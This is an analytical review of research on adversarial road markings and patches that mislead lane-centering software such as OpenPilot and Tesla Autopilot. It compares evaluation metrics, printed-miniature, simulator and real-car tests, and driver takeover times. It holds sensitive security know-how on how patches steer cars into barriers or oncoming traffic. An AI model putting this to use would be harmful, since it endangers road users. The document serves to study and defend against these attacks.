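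The researchers hand-labeled the lane lines in 2,000 frames from 100 one-second comma2k19 clips to compare the measures on the same recordings. They tested the same four detectors with and without a white-box patch.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | E2E-LD, no attack | Accuracy, patch | E2E-LD, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
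| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, a gap of 15 percentage points between SCNN and PolyLaneNet had almost no effect on the car. Under attack, the two rankings differ only in PolyLaneNet's position, so the change of recordings may partly explain the mismatch in the 2021 comparison. In one TuSimple image from Sato and Chen, the patch bent SCNN's lines sharply, while PolyLaneNet's stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. SCNN still had the higher accuracy, 63% against 51%.

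The researchers also calculated how closely each measure followed E2E-LD from clip to clip. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relation. These are averages over the four detectors:

| Measure | No attack | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| F1 | −0.58 | −0.14 |
| Average distance between detected and real lines, seen from above | 0.41 | 0.29 |
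| PSLD | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The negative correlations between accuracy and deviation mean that the car stayed closer to the centre in clips where the detector scored higher. Sato and Chen read them the opposite way, as a sign that better benchmark scores may have made driving worse. They probably treated E2E-LD, the deviation measure, as a score where higher is better, since the text also describes the smallest deviation as the highest.

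Accuracy predicted the car's deviation about as well as PSLD did in normal driving, but it barely predicted it under attack, when prediction matters most for security. Each correlation compares clips for a single detector, so the results don't show whether a car drives better with a detector that has a better benchmark score.

The 0.95 for PSLD also needs some caution, because the measure seems to include much of the deviation it is supposed to predict. Under attack, the researchers calculated PSLD from frames redrawn for the car's position as it left the lane. Producing those frames also requires the closed-loop simulation that PSLD was meant to avoid. The 0.59 in normal driving is a fairer test, since those frames came from the original recordings.

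Measuring distances from above did worse than PSLD in both conditions. Distant points have the largest errors in metres, so they dominate the average even though they influence steering the least. Giving them less weight might help, but the researchers saw no principled way to choose the weights without simulating the car's control.

### What a distance in metres leaves out

E2E-LD is the same whether a car moves 0.7 m toward an empty hard shoulder or toward a lorry. *EPSM* (2025), a proposed safety score for perception systems, partly addresses this. It combines the sideways error of the detected lane with the distance at which the system detects it, and adds the likely impact speed if the detected lane reaches into oncoming traffic.

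The car's heading matters too. In the bicycle-model calculation from the section on the dirty road patch, the car was 0.73 m off course after one second and pointed 6.3° outward. At 20 m/s it was moving sideways at about 2.2 m/s, so it would drift another metre sideways in less than half a second unless it was steered back. A car that had settled 0.73 m from the centre would have the same E2E-LD. The one-second limit also excludes what happens after the patch, when the software may detect the real lane again and recover.

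*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes a planning benchmark in which a car fails the lane-keeping test after two seconds at more than 0.5 m from the centre of its route. A brief swerve over the line can therefore pass, although a separate test checks whether the car has left the drivable area. The timer also pauses inside intersections, so it would not have counted the Tesla's turn across the junction in 2019 and would have started only once the car was in the oncoming lane.

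None of these distances includes a driver who takes the wheel.

### Have researchers changed how they test?

Studies of attacks and of production cars now often measure the car's movement. *AD²* (2026) attacks end-to-end driving models, which predict the car's path directly from images, and records the distance from the lane centre at every step of a closed-loop simulation. Chen and colleagues report accidents and the smallest distance to the lane lines. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset of production cars using lane keeping assistance on real roads, includes the distance from the lane centre and the steering angle.

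Benchmarks for lane detectors have changed less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, still compare conventional detectors by accuracy and F1 on images with shadows, reflections and tyre marks. They add closed-loop case studies, but the one with OpenPilot covers only eight scenes, each repeated five times. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes average precision, another detection score, as a standard measure for systems that build lane maps while driving. It says that, for single frames, such a score combines missed lanes, false lanes, confidence and geometry. It tests for failure using the geometric error of lanes within 25 m of the car.

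A single-image score also can't measure how much perception error the feedback loop will tolerate. In simulations for *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026), the car kept its lane on two tracks with perception noise of up to 1.8% and 2.0%, respectively. When the noise rose to 2.0% on the first track and 2.3% on the second, the car left the centre of the lane in the curves and failed to complete the track.

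Research on whole driving systems has a similar problem with open-loop tests, in which the model's output never affects its next input. *LaWanle* (2026) calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results well documented. But the two were related in *DriveE2E* (2025), where the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst, and two models with good open-loop results drove well.

Closed-loop scores can also mislead, because they depend on the controller that turns the model's output into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark, hides some models' errors much more than others', so scores obtained with it are not comparable. Sato and Chen expected the choice of controller to affect their results only slightly, since lane centering simply follows a smooth line, but they tested only OpenPilot's controller.

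## What has been tested on roads, and what only in simulation or in miniature?

A mark on the road can cause a crash only if several things happen in turn. The mark has to appear to the camera roughly as its designer intended. The software has to misread the lane and steer in response, then keep misreading the road as the car moves and the camera's view changes. The driver and the car's other safety systems have to respond too late or not at all, and something has to be in the car's path.

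Sato and colleagues tested the dirty road patch in four ways, each time checking some of these links and assuming the rest. The Tesla tests by Tencent Keen Security Lab and by Jing and colleagues covered more of the links in one run, but on a different kind of road.

| Test | Mark | Lane detection | Car's movement | Camera's next view | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings | Drawn into real pictures | Real software | Calculated | Redrawn from the recording | None |
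| Printed miniature | Printed on paper | Real software and camera | None | Camera fixed during measurements | None |
| Simulator | Computer image | Real software | Calculated, including the tyres | Generated for the new position | Simulated |
| Toyota Camry | None | Recorded false lanes replace it | Real | No effect on the detected lane | Real, with cardboard boxes |
| Tesla | Stickers on the ground | Real software and camera | Real | Real | None |

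None of these tests measured how a driver reacts.

In the edited recordings, the patch was added digitally, without being printed or filmed, and a formula calculated the car's movement. The other three patch tests are more realistic in some of these respects, but usually less realistic in other ways.

### A road printed on paper

To test whether the pattern survives printing, Sato and colleagues built a road at one-twelfth scale. They used an ordinary office laser printer to print a patch and an overhead picture of a real road, joined the road sheets into a long straight strip and laid the patch on top. They then put OpenPilot's dashcam device on a tripod to match its position in a Toyota RAV4 on a highway with 3.6 m lanes. The model lane was 30 cm wide, and the patch measured 40 cm by 1 m, equivalent to 4.8 m by 12 m on a real road.

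The camera was stationary, so the researchers compared steering angles rather than driving paths. When they designed the patch, their program calculated that OpenPilot would command a steering angle of 23.4° to the left from this position. With the printed patch in front of the real camera, OpenPilot commanded 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch.

(The project page gives 22.3° instead of 24.5°. Both figures are 1.1° away from the designed angle, so the 4.7% difference that the paper reports is the same either way. The paper's table of lighting conditions supports 24.5°.)

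The researchers repeated the measurement under 12 combinations of studio lights, ceiling light and window blinds. In the ten brightest, the demanded steering angle stayed between 23.9° and 24.5°. In the two darkest, at 160 and 15 lux, it fell to 20.7° and 20.2°, still a strong turn to the left. The researchers think the camera's automatic exposure helped the attack by keeping the pictures at a similar brightness in all but those two conditions.

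However, the brightest condition tested was only 1,210 lux. In the paper's reference table, that corresponds to midday under cloud, while bright sunlight is about 111,000 lux. A camera's automatic exposure might compensate for the extra brightness, but it can't remove a hard shadow across half the patch or a reflection from its surface. The test also left out wet roads and headlights at night.

The researchers then moved the camera to 45 positions, at distances equivalent to 5 to 9 m from the patch and at nine points across the lane. The demanded steering angle stayed between 23.2° and 26.1° to the left. At the designed position it was 25.6°, about a degree more than in the other test in similar light. The close match between 23.4° and 24.5° is therefore probably partly luck.

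A car at 45 mph covers the 4 m between the nearest and farthest positions in 0.2 seconds, or four camera frames. The whole attack takes about a second, and by the end the car is on the patch and points several degrees to one side. The 45 measurements don't include views from that position and angle. The researchers also filmed the detected lanes while moving the camera toward and around the patch, and the lines kept bending left. But OpenPilot's steering did not control the camera's movement, so the test was still open-loop.

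The researchers argue that measuring the steering angle is equivalent to measuring the car's sideways movement, because a series of large steering angles produces a large movement. That is true of a series, but because of the steering limit, the demand for 24.5° has to last almost a second. A fixed camera may also make the attack look stronger than it is, because OpenPilot carries information over from earlier frames. The fixed camera keeps supplying the same misleading view, while a car arriving at the patch has just recorded frames of a normal lane.

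The miniature test shows that an ordinary printer and OpenPilot's camera preserve enough of the pattern to bend the detected lane. It is weaker evidence about whether this patch would push a car out of its lane. In the edited recordings, patches 12 m long succeeded in only about two thirds of scenarios.

### Crashes in a simulator

To add the missing movement, Sato and colleagues connected OpenPilot 0.6.6 to LGSVL, a driving simulator that generates camera images and calculates how a car moves, including the effect of tyre grip, which the bicycle model ignores. This version of OpenPilot had been the hardest to attack in the edited recordings.

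In one scene, the car drove at 65 mph on a highway with a concrete barrier on its left. In the other, it drove at 45 mph on a local road while a truck approached in the opposite lane. The car started 50 or 100 m before the patch, at one of nine points across its lane, for a total of 18 starting positions.

| Scene | Lane width | Mean greatest sideways movement | Mean time to success | Successful runs |
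|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway with barrier | 3.6 m | 0.76 m | 0.97 s | 100 of 100 |
| Local road with truck | 2.7 m | 0.55 m | 1.36 s | 100 of 100 |

The car hit the barrier or the truck from every starting position. The researchers describe ten runs from each of the 18 positions, or 180 runs per scene, but their results table lists 100. Without the attack, the car strayed less than 2 cm from its course on average and never crashed. For comparison, the project page also lists videos of the car driving over a patch without the pattern.

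The patch was 5.4 m wide and 70 m long (378 m²), almost twice as long as the longest patch in the edited recordings. A car at 65 mph takes 2.4 seconds to drive over it. On the highway the attack needed only 0.97 seconds, so a shorter patch might have been enough, but the researchers don't report testing one in the simulator. Their 100% result is for a patch that would be even harder to lay on a real road than the ones discussed so far.

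The 18 starting positions also tested less variety than it might seem, because the patch was far enough ahead that the car steered back toward the middle of its lane before the patch took effect. The edited recordings were a harder test because the car could start near a lane line with the patch only 6 or 7 m away, and the success rate was lower.

The collisions depended on what the researchers put beside the lane. A car centered in the highway lane is 0.735 m from the line, and its maximum sideways movement averaged 0.76 m, so the barrier must have stood almost on the line. A road with a shoulder would have given the car more room and the software more time to find the real lane again. On the local road, the collision required the truck to arrive at the right moment. The simulations show that leaving the lane can cause an immediate crash, but their 100% collision rate is not the probability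 of a crash on an ordinary road.

The simulator also could not produce pictures fast enough to run in real time, so the researchers advanced it one frame at a time. For each frame, OpenPilot calculated its steering, and the simulated car then moved forward for five steps of a hundredth of a second each. This kept events in the right order but left out the delays that a real camera, computer and steering motor would add. Those delays would probably slow the attack slightly, but they would also slow any correction.

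It is harder to judge how much computer-generated pictures differ from real ones. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from CARLA, another driving simulator. They trained the lane detector LaneATT on three collections of real road pictures. Its F1 scores were 97%, 77% and 94% on real test pictures from those collections but only 48%, 56% and 58% on simulated ones. Some of that drop comes from the shadows, reflections and road damage they added to the simulated roads. But further training on simulated pictures raised the scores by 9 to 15 points, so the look of the pictures probably mattered too.

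OpenPilot held its lane to within 2 cm on the clean LGSVL road. The simulator can't show whether OpenPilot would react to the same stained pattern on real asphalt.

### A real car without a patch

The simulator also left out the other assistance systems that cars normally have. Sato and colleagues therefore installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, where it provided lane centering, lane departure warning and cruise control that follows the traffic ahead. The Camry's own systems provided forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

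The test took place in daylight on a rarely used dead-end road. The researchers put cardboard boxes just outside the car's lane to represent a barrier or an oncoming vehicle. The car drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage on the Camry.

The researchers used attack trace injection instead of putting a patch on the road. They changed OpenPilot's code to replace its live lane detection with a sequence of false lanes recorded in their simulator at the same speed. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lanes, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten runs without the false lanes, it never touched a box. The researchers attribute the variation between front and side collisions to small differences in the car's control and in when they started the attack.

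This test covers the steps after lane detection. It shows that a real car will follow false lanes far enough to hit something beside its own lane. But the false lanes were recorded in advance, so nothing the Camry's camera captured could change them. This removed the feedback that normally corrects lane centering. With a real patch, the software might have detected the true lane again halfway through the turn.

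In their workshop paper, Sato and colleagues call injection common practice in testing physical attacks on computer-controlled machines. It is a reasonable way to study what happens after a system has been fooled. In the summary of their main paper, they go further and report that "our attack can cause a 100% collision rate" even with automatic emergency braking. For the Camry, that result shows the effect of the injected false lanes, and it applies to the patch only if the patch would have produced them.

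Ten trials is also a small sample, even though all ten ended in collisions. If the true collision rate were 75%, about one in 18 sets of ten trials would still produce ten collisions.

### Why the car's safety systems did not prevent the collisions

OpenPilot's lane departure warning did not trigger in any of the ten runs because it uses the same lane detection as the steering. The software detected a lane curving to the left and placed the car near the middle of it, so it registered no departure. The warning was therefore not the independent check a driver might expect.

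A warning system with its own camera and software would be a better check, but the Camry test could not evaluate one. The road was clean, with normal lines and no patch, so an alarm would not have shown that the system could resist the patch.

The cruise control did nothing because there was no vehicle ahead to follow.

Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph the car travels 5.8 m in that time, but it needs almost 10 m to stop when braking hard on a dry road (8 m/s²). Even if the brakes had been fully on from the moment of the warning, the car would have hit the box at about 18 mph.

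The warning probably came so late because the boxes stood outside the lane, though the researchers do not give a reason. A car going straight would have passed them safely, as it did in the ten runs without an attack. A system that warned about every object beside the lane would sound constantly on a street with parked cars. The boxes became a threat only once the Camry had turned toward them, and by then it was close. The researchers do not report whether the five warnings came in the five frontal collisions.

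Automatic emergency braking never activated. The researchers suspect this is because, according to the Camry's manual, the system acts only when a collision is extremely likely. Designers have good reason to be cautious, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

The boxes may also be part of the explanation. Braking systems of this kind usually combine a camera with radar, and empty cardboard reflects radar weakly. In the workshop paper, the researchers acknowledge that their boxes were smaller than crash-test targets, but reply that an attacker could fill such boxes with heavy weights. This would make a collision more damaging but would not make the boxes look more like a car. In half the runs, the side of the Camry hit the boxes, so they may never have been in the area ahead of the car that the system monitors.

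The researchers also compare their result with a reported 60% failure rate for automatic emergency braking in popular cars. The cited article's title, *Does Your Car Have Automated Emergency Braking? It's a Big Fail for Pedestrians*, suggests that this figure comes from tests with pedestrians, so it may have little relevance to boxes. In the Camry test, one car's braking system did not react to cardboard boxes beside its lane, but it might have reacted to a truck or a concrete barrier.

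### The full-size test that nobody has reported

Sato and colleagues did not drive a real car over a full-size printed patch. They state on their project page that they did not confirm the whole attack with a real vehicle.

They give two reasons. The first is that they had no access to a private test site, and laying a patch on a public road would have been unethical and illegal. The second is that they considered the test unsafe at 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage. The second reason is less convincing, since they did drive the Camry into boxes at that speed. Other organisations do test production cars under difficult conditions. In simulated rain tests by AAA (2021), the American motoring organisation, cars with lane keeping assistance crossed the lane marker in 69% of runs.

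The miniature, simulator and Camry results came from different setups, so they can't be combined into a single demonstration of the attack. The miniature test showed that the printed pattern fools the camera, but it used a 12 m patch and a fixed camera. The simulator test showed that the error lasts long enough to cause a crash, but it used a 70 m patch, an older version of OpenPilot and a car travelling at 45 or 65 mph. The Camry test showed that a real car follows false lanes, but the car drove at 28 mph with no patch. No one has tested whether a printed patch on asphalt keeps misleading a real camera for about twenty frames in a row while the car turns.

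In the Tesla tests, the camera's view of the stickers did change as the car turned. These tests are better evidence than the patch studies that a mark on the road can steer a production car, but only where lane lines are missing, and the number of attempts was not reported. For roads with intact lines, the evidence for the patch comes from tests of separate parts of the attack.

### Later tests

A limited search of research preprints, including those from 2025 and 2026, found no test of a full-size printed dirty road patch with a real car. The search could easily have missed a company's internal tests or a paper that describes the attack in different terms.

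The closest result comes from *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, which tested a real car on the road but used a pattern of light and shadow instead of a printed patch. Other researchers have tended to build on the 2021 results without repeating them on a road. In 2025, for example, Chen and colleagues simulated the patch by injecting errors into the network's output, using values from earlier studies.

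Other recent work shows why the missing test is needed. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a case in CARLA where patches made a driving model aim left on a straight road, but the steering commands stayed as they were in normal driving. OpenPilot did turn in LGSVL, so its controller does not block the attack in this way.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks that caused misdetections more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the overall driving system, and it calls for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. It also says the dirty road patch was shown to cause lane departures within a driver's reaction time, but doesn't mention that those departures were simulated.

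Attacks on lane detection can also work less well in real scenes than in digital pictures. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker builds into a network by tampering with its training data. Traffic cones triggered the fault. In 100 pictures taken on closed roads by day and night, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, less often than in simulation. The researchers expected a drop because they had not retrained the network on real scenes. A cone is very different from an optimised patch, so this result can't be used to estimate how often the patch would succeed.

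Some physical attacks work in a closed loop. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to go straight and showed its camera a series of patterns on a phone screen. In one of the two test environments, the left-turn pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5° to the left, and the right-turn pattern produced one of 13.1° to the right. The vehicle completed the planned sequence in both environments. But a bright screen that can switch patterns during the drive gives an attacker far more control than a fixed print on the ground.

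### Has anyone used such markings maliciously?

The experiments can't show whether anyone has carried out such an attack, because the researchers studied software and test cars and did not examine crash records. Sato and colleagues describe what an attacker could do but cite no case in which someone has done it, which is weak evidence that no such case exists.

Crash statistics might not reveal a deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues found that national crash databases in the US and the UK both list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. These categories can record that something on or near the road made it hard to see, but not whether someone had put a marking there on purpose or whether lane-centering software had misread it. To establish that, investigators would need a record of the lanes the software detected before the crash and a chance to examine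 the road before anyone removed the marking.

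## Can the driver or automatic braking stop the car in time?

In 2019, Tesla wrote that the altered road was "not a real-world concern" because a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" with the wheel or the brakes and must always be ready to do so. Tencent Keen Security Lab published this reply along with its findings. Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic* reproduces a longer statement in which Tesla applied the same argument to every finding that depended on changing the car's surroundings.

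The argument that a driver can correct the steering has some force, because the stickers mislead the camera but leave the steering wheel and pedals working, and Tesla's instructions require the driver to supervise Autosteer. A test in which nobody touches the controls, such as the crossroads test by Jing and colleagues, leaves out the driver who is supposed to catch this kind of error. Tesla also said that in many years of having cars on the road it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the laboratory's report.

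A driver can take over, but there is disagreement about whether they can do so in time. In the edited recordings, the dirty road patch took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car to the lane line. Sato and colleagues compare this with an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds and conclude that even a fully attentive driver, ready to take over as soon as the attack takes effect, would be too late.

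### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

Sato and colleagues assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, a figure from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers. According to the handbook, an average driver needs 2.5 to 2.75 seconds, of which 1.75 seconds is for recognising a hazard after first seeing it and 0.75 to 1 second is for acting. Two British guides and the National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest figure to avoid exaggerating their attack.

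The researchers acknowledge that these times are for braking, but argue that the figure also suits steering when lane centering is on. In ordinary driving, people steer all the time but brake only when something happens, so they have to move a foot to brake, while their hands are already steering. When the software steers, the driver's hands are idle too.

The 0.75 seconds is reasonable for a driver whose hands are in their lap. A driver who follows Tesla's instructions already has both hands on the wheel, which may remove much of that delay. The driver may also feel the wheel turn before seeing the car drift. In the steering calculation for the dirty road patch, the steering wheel has turned 12.5° after half a second, while the car has moved only 9 cm sideways.

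The 1.75 seconds may be too long as well. The National Safety Council uses its 3 seconds to calculate the minimum space between vehicles, which has to allow for slow drivers. Jing and colleagues used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for the whole reaction. With those values and the full patch, the car still reaches the lane line before the driver reacts, but 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before instead of 1.6.

The choice of reaction time matters more for the smaller versions of the patch. The eight-piece version took 1.28 seconds on average to succeed, and the six-piece version took 1.63 seconds. Any attack that worked within 2.5 seconds counted as a success, so some of these successes left a driver who needs 1.3 seconds to react enough time to start steering back. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel might well stop some of those attacks.

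Sato and colleagues call a reaction time of 2.5 seconds conservative and their results a lower bound, since people who rely on automation tend to react late. They cite a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot by Loeb and colleagues in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. That is a good reason to expect many slow reactions, but Sato and colleagues also make their claim about fully attentive drivers, for whom 2.5 seconds is probably an overestimate.

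### The patch comes into view before the car drifts

The comparison of 0.9 with 2.5 seconds counts time from when the car begins to drift, but the patch is visible before then. According to Sato and colleagues, the patch takes effect about one second before the car reaches the line, when it is 7 m from the driver's eyes. At 45 mph, the patch would be about 37 m away 2.5 seconds before the car reaches the line, and 47 m away 3 seconds before.

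A driver who sees the patch at 37 m and decides to take the wheel therefore has 1.5 seconds before the drift begins and 2.5 seconds before the car reaches the line. Those 2.5 seconds just match the reaction time that Sato and colleagues assume, but are too short for a driver who needs 3 seconds. A driver who sees nothing wrong with the patch and waits until the car drifts has only about a second before it reaches the line. Tesla's argument can work for a driver who reacts to the patch, but it probably fails for one who reacts only to the drift.

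Many drivers would probably do something in between, such as leaving the system on but gripping the wheel more firmly. People usually react faster to something they half expect, so these drivers might need less than the 1.75 seconds. None of the studies measured this.

At the Tesla crossroads, the car was travelling at around 40 km/h, and the lane lines ended at the junction, which gave the driver a reason to be ready. The driver would therefore probably have had longer than the 0.918 seconds that Jing and colleagues calculated, though nobody has measured how much longer.

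### What drivers decided from pictures

Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people on whether the patch makes drivers wary, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They explained lane centering with demonstration videos and asked participants to imagine driving with it switched on. They then showed pictures of a local road from the driver's seat, as it would look 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car reached the lane line. For each picture, participants chose whether to take over.

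The participants saw the patch at three levels of visibility, and a plain patch for comparison. The researchers described the survey as one about road surfaces and did not mention security. The participants were 32 years old on average. All of them had driving experience, and 79% had used some form of lane centering.

Even with the most visible pattern, under 25% of people chose to take over by the last picture, just before the attack would take effect. At 2.5 and 3 seconds before it would take effect, the share was under 20%. For the two fainter patterns, it was under 15% at those times, about the same as for the plain patch, so the pattern added little to people's suspicion at that distance.

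These results fit the researchers' claim that most people would not see the patch as a reason to switch lane centering off. But if people behaved on the road as they did in the survey, the most visible patch would fail against up to a quarter of drivers, because they would switch lane centering off before it had any effect. The 100% success rate in the edited recordings would apply only to the rest.

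However, the survey is a weak guide to real driving. The participants looked at still pictures with nothing at stake, and they knew they would be asked about the road surface. A driver who has spent an hour on a highway gets no such prompt. On the other hand, a still picture doesn't show the patch growing as the car approaches, and the participants couldn't move a hand to the wheel before deciding whether to take over.

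The researchers also accepted only people who would leave the system on for the same road without a patch, because the attack targets people who like to use lane centering and because this requirement filtered out random answers. But the requirement also removed the most cautious drivers from the sample, which lowers the share who take over.

Sato and colleagues expect the real share to be lower still, because patches on a highway are farther away when the driver has to decide, and because a patch drawn into a picture may look less natural than a printed one. Both reasons are plausible, but the survey tested neither. Its last picture showed the moment just before the car drifted, so the survey did not measure how people respond once the car starts to turn.

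### How quickly people take the wheel

Researchers who study the handover from car to driver call a fault that triggers no alert a silent failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* includes among the causes a system that misclassifies something on the road without detecting the error. A patch that bends the detected lane fits this description. The system keeps steering as if the detected lane were correct, and the driver has to notice the problem without a warning.

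The closest measurements come from *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a study with 32 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car used Level 2 automation to steer and control its speed until it reached the limits of its steering in a bend. None of the drivers managed to keep it out of the oncoming lane.

The study identified an extra component of the reaction, which it calls hands-on time. With this included, drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer. That is faster than the 2.5-second braking reaction time that Sato and colleagues used, but slower than the 0.9 seconds the full patch takes to move the car to the line. This better estimate still supports the conclusion that the car usually reaches the line before the driver steers, but the margin is much smaller.

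Whether a car that reaches the lane line then crashes depends on how far it goes before the driver's correction stops its sideways movement. If the driver starts to steer back 1.18 seconds after the first misread frame, the car is by then 1.2 m off its path and moving sideways at about 3 m/s, according to the formula for hard steering at 45 mph. If the driver can slow that movement at 5 m/s², the car drifts another 0.9 m and, in a 3.6 m lane, ends up about 1.4 m over the line. A car of the same size in the middle of the next lane would be 0.735 m from that line, so the two would collide if they were side by side.

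This is a rough estimate. Tyre slip and gentler steering would reduce the distance, while the time the driver needs to turn the wheel back would add to it. Even so, a driver who reacts a few tenths of a second too late to stay within the lane line may still be able to avoid a collision, especially on a road with a wide shoulder.

Tesla's statement mentions the brakes as well as the wheel, but braking alone would help less than steering. In the same calculation, the car points 6.3° outward after one second. If the driver then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², without steering, the car needs 25 m to stop and moves another 2.7 m sideways. Braking would make the impact slower, but the car would still leave its lane.

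Automatic steering may also make the driver's correction worse. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that drivers normally look where they want to go and steer to match, but this link between gaze and steering breaks down when the car steers for them. It cites an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering strayed farther sideways and came closer in time to a collision than drivers who had been steering all along.

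A second test in the forensic study is relevant to the word "easily" in Tesla's statement. The simulated car braked hard for no reason, and the driver could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 people, 25 failed to do so, although half of the group had received the kind of information that a real car's manual gives. The failure rate doesn't apply directly to steering back into a lane, because accelerating during an emergency stop is more counterintuitive. But drivers may still fail to use an easy control in the short time available.

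### A simulated driver with automatic braking

Chen and colleagues simulated the driver, automatic emergency braking and OpenPilot together. They connected OpenPilot 0.9.7 to the MetaDrive driving simulator and had the car travel at 50 mph toward a slower vehicle in six traffic situations, including one where the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly and one where a car cut in from the next lane. They ran each situation ten times from each of two starting distances, for a total of 120 runs per type of attack.

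Chen and colleagues injected the patch's effect into the output of the neural network instead of adding a patch to the pictures. For the steering attack, they changed the desired curvature, which is OpenPilot's target for how sharply to turn, by 3% while the car crossed the patch area. This corresponded to as much as 10° of steering. A separate distance attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead, to imitate a patch on its rear, and a mixed attack combined the two. Without any intervention, all the attacked runs ended in an accident. In the steering attack, the car always left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

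The simulated driver steered back to the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after the car came within 0.5 m of a line. The driver braked and kept the wheel still 2.5 seconds after a forward collision warning or another sign of danger ahead. Automatic braking used the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed.

These are the shares of accidents that each combination prevented. "Command limits" are a simulated copy of the range checks in OpenPilot's hardware.

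| Intervention | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Automatic braking with OpenPilot's distance data | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Automatic braking with its own sensor | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with OpenPilot's data | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 53.33% | 51.67% |
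| Learned baseline | 40.00% | 23.08% |

Even the best combination failed to prevent nearly half of the accidents in the steering attack. Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with driver action alone and varied the driver's reaction time.

| Reaction time | Steering attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 48.33% | 69.17% |
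| 3.0 s | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 40.00% | 53.33% |

In the steering attack, a driver who reacted in one second did far better than the rest. The smaller differences mean little, since a driver who took 3 seconds to react did slightly better than one who took 2.5, probably by chance.

In the study by Sato and colleagues, the car left its lane in 0.9 seconds, too soon for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. The simulated driver still prevented almost half of the accidents, probably because the simulated attack was much slower. In a 3.6 m lane, a car as wide as the one in the patch study comes within 0.5 m of the line after drifting 0.24 m. With hard steering at 45 mph, it would touch the line 0.3 seconds later, too soon even for the one-second driver. The simulated attack's 3% change in curvature is mild by comparison.

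In some runs, the simulated driver may also have already been about to steer for reasons unrelated to the attack. Even without an attack, OpenPilot came within 0.5 m of a line in four of the six situations, and within 7 cm in one of them. So the 48.33% and 77.5% are useful for comparing reaction times within this simulation, but they don't predict how many drivers would escape a dirty road patch.

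The lane departure warning is another weak point. It did not sound in the Camry test because it relied on the same misled lane detection as the steering. Chen and colleagues list the desired curvature as the only value that their steering attack changed, so their simulated warning probably used correct lane positions, although they don't say so. A real patch bends the detected lines and would suppress the warning when the driver needs it. A driver watching the road can still notice that the line is close, but may take longer without an alarm.

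### Why the brakes helped against a steering attack

Automatic emergency braking detects possible collisions ahead but cannot return a car to its lane. On its own, it still prevented 40.83% of accidents in the steering attack, because the car was accelerating toward a slower vehicle. The system braked for that vehicle and stopped the car before it left the lane.

This depended on having a vehicle in front, which all six situations had. Sato and colleagues designed their patch for free-flowing traffic, with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead, where automatic braking would have had nothing to react to.

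The simulated brakes also engaged early. They first activate when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph, they therefore apply 90% of their force when a collision is less than 5.9 seconds away. A production car that braked this early would annoy its driver in busy traffic. In the Camry test, even the warning came only half a second before impact, and the brakes never activated.

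In the distance attack, automatic brakes with their own sensor prevented 100% of accidents, while those that relied on the falsified distance prevented 19.17%. In the steering attack, which left the distance data unchanged, giving the brakes their own sensor made almost no difference.

Sato and colleagues add that braking can create a new danger. A car that makes an emergency stop partly outside its lane can still be hit by others that fail to stop or give way.

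### When the brakes and the driver conflict

In the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but combinations that included automatic braking prevented only 50% to 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the order of priority in their simulation, in which automatic braking overrides the driver. Most of the accidents were lane departures, which steering corrects better than braking. If automatic braking takes over just as the driver wants to steer back, the car may slow down but still leave its lane.

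Their results only partly support this. The combinations with automatic braking also included the command limits, which had already lowered the driver's figure from 69.17% to 38.33% without automatic braking. Adding automatic braking raised the figure again. A test with the driver and automatic braking but without the limits would show how much of the loss is due to the braking, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

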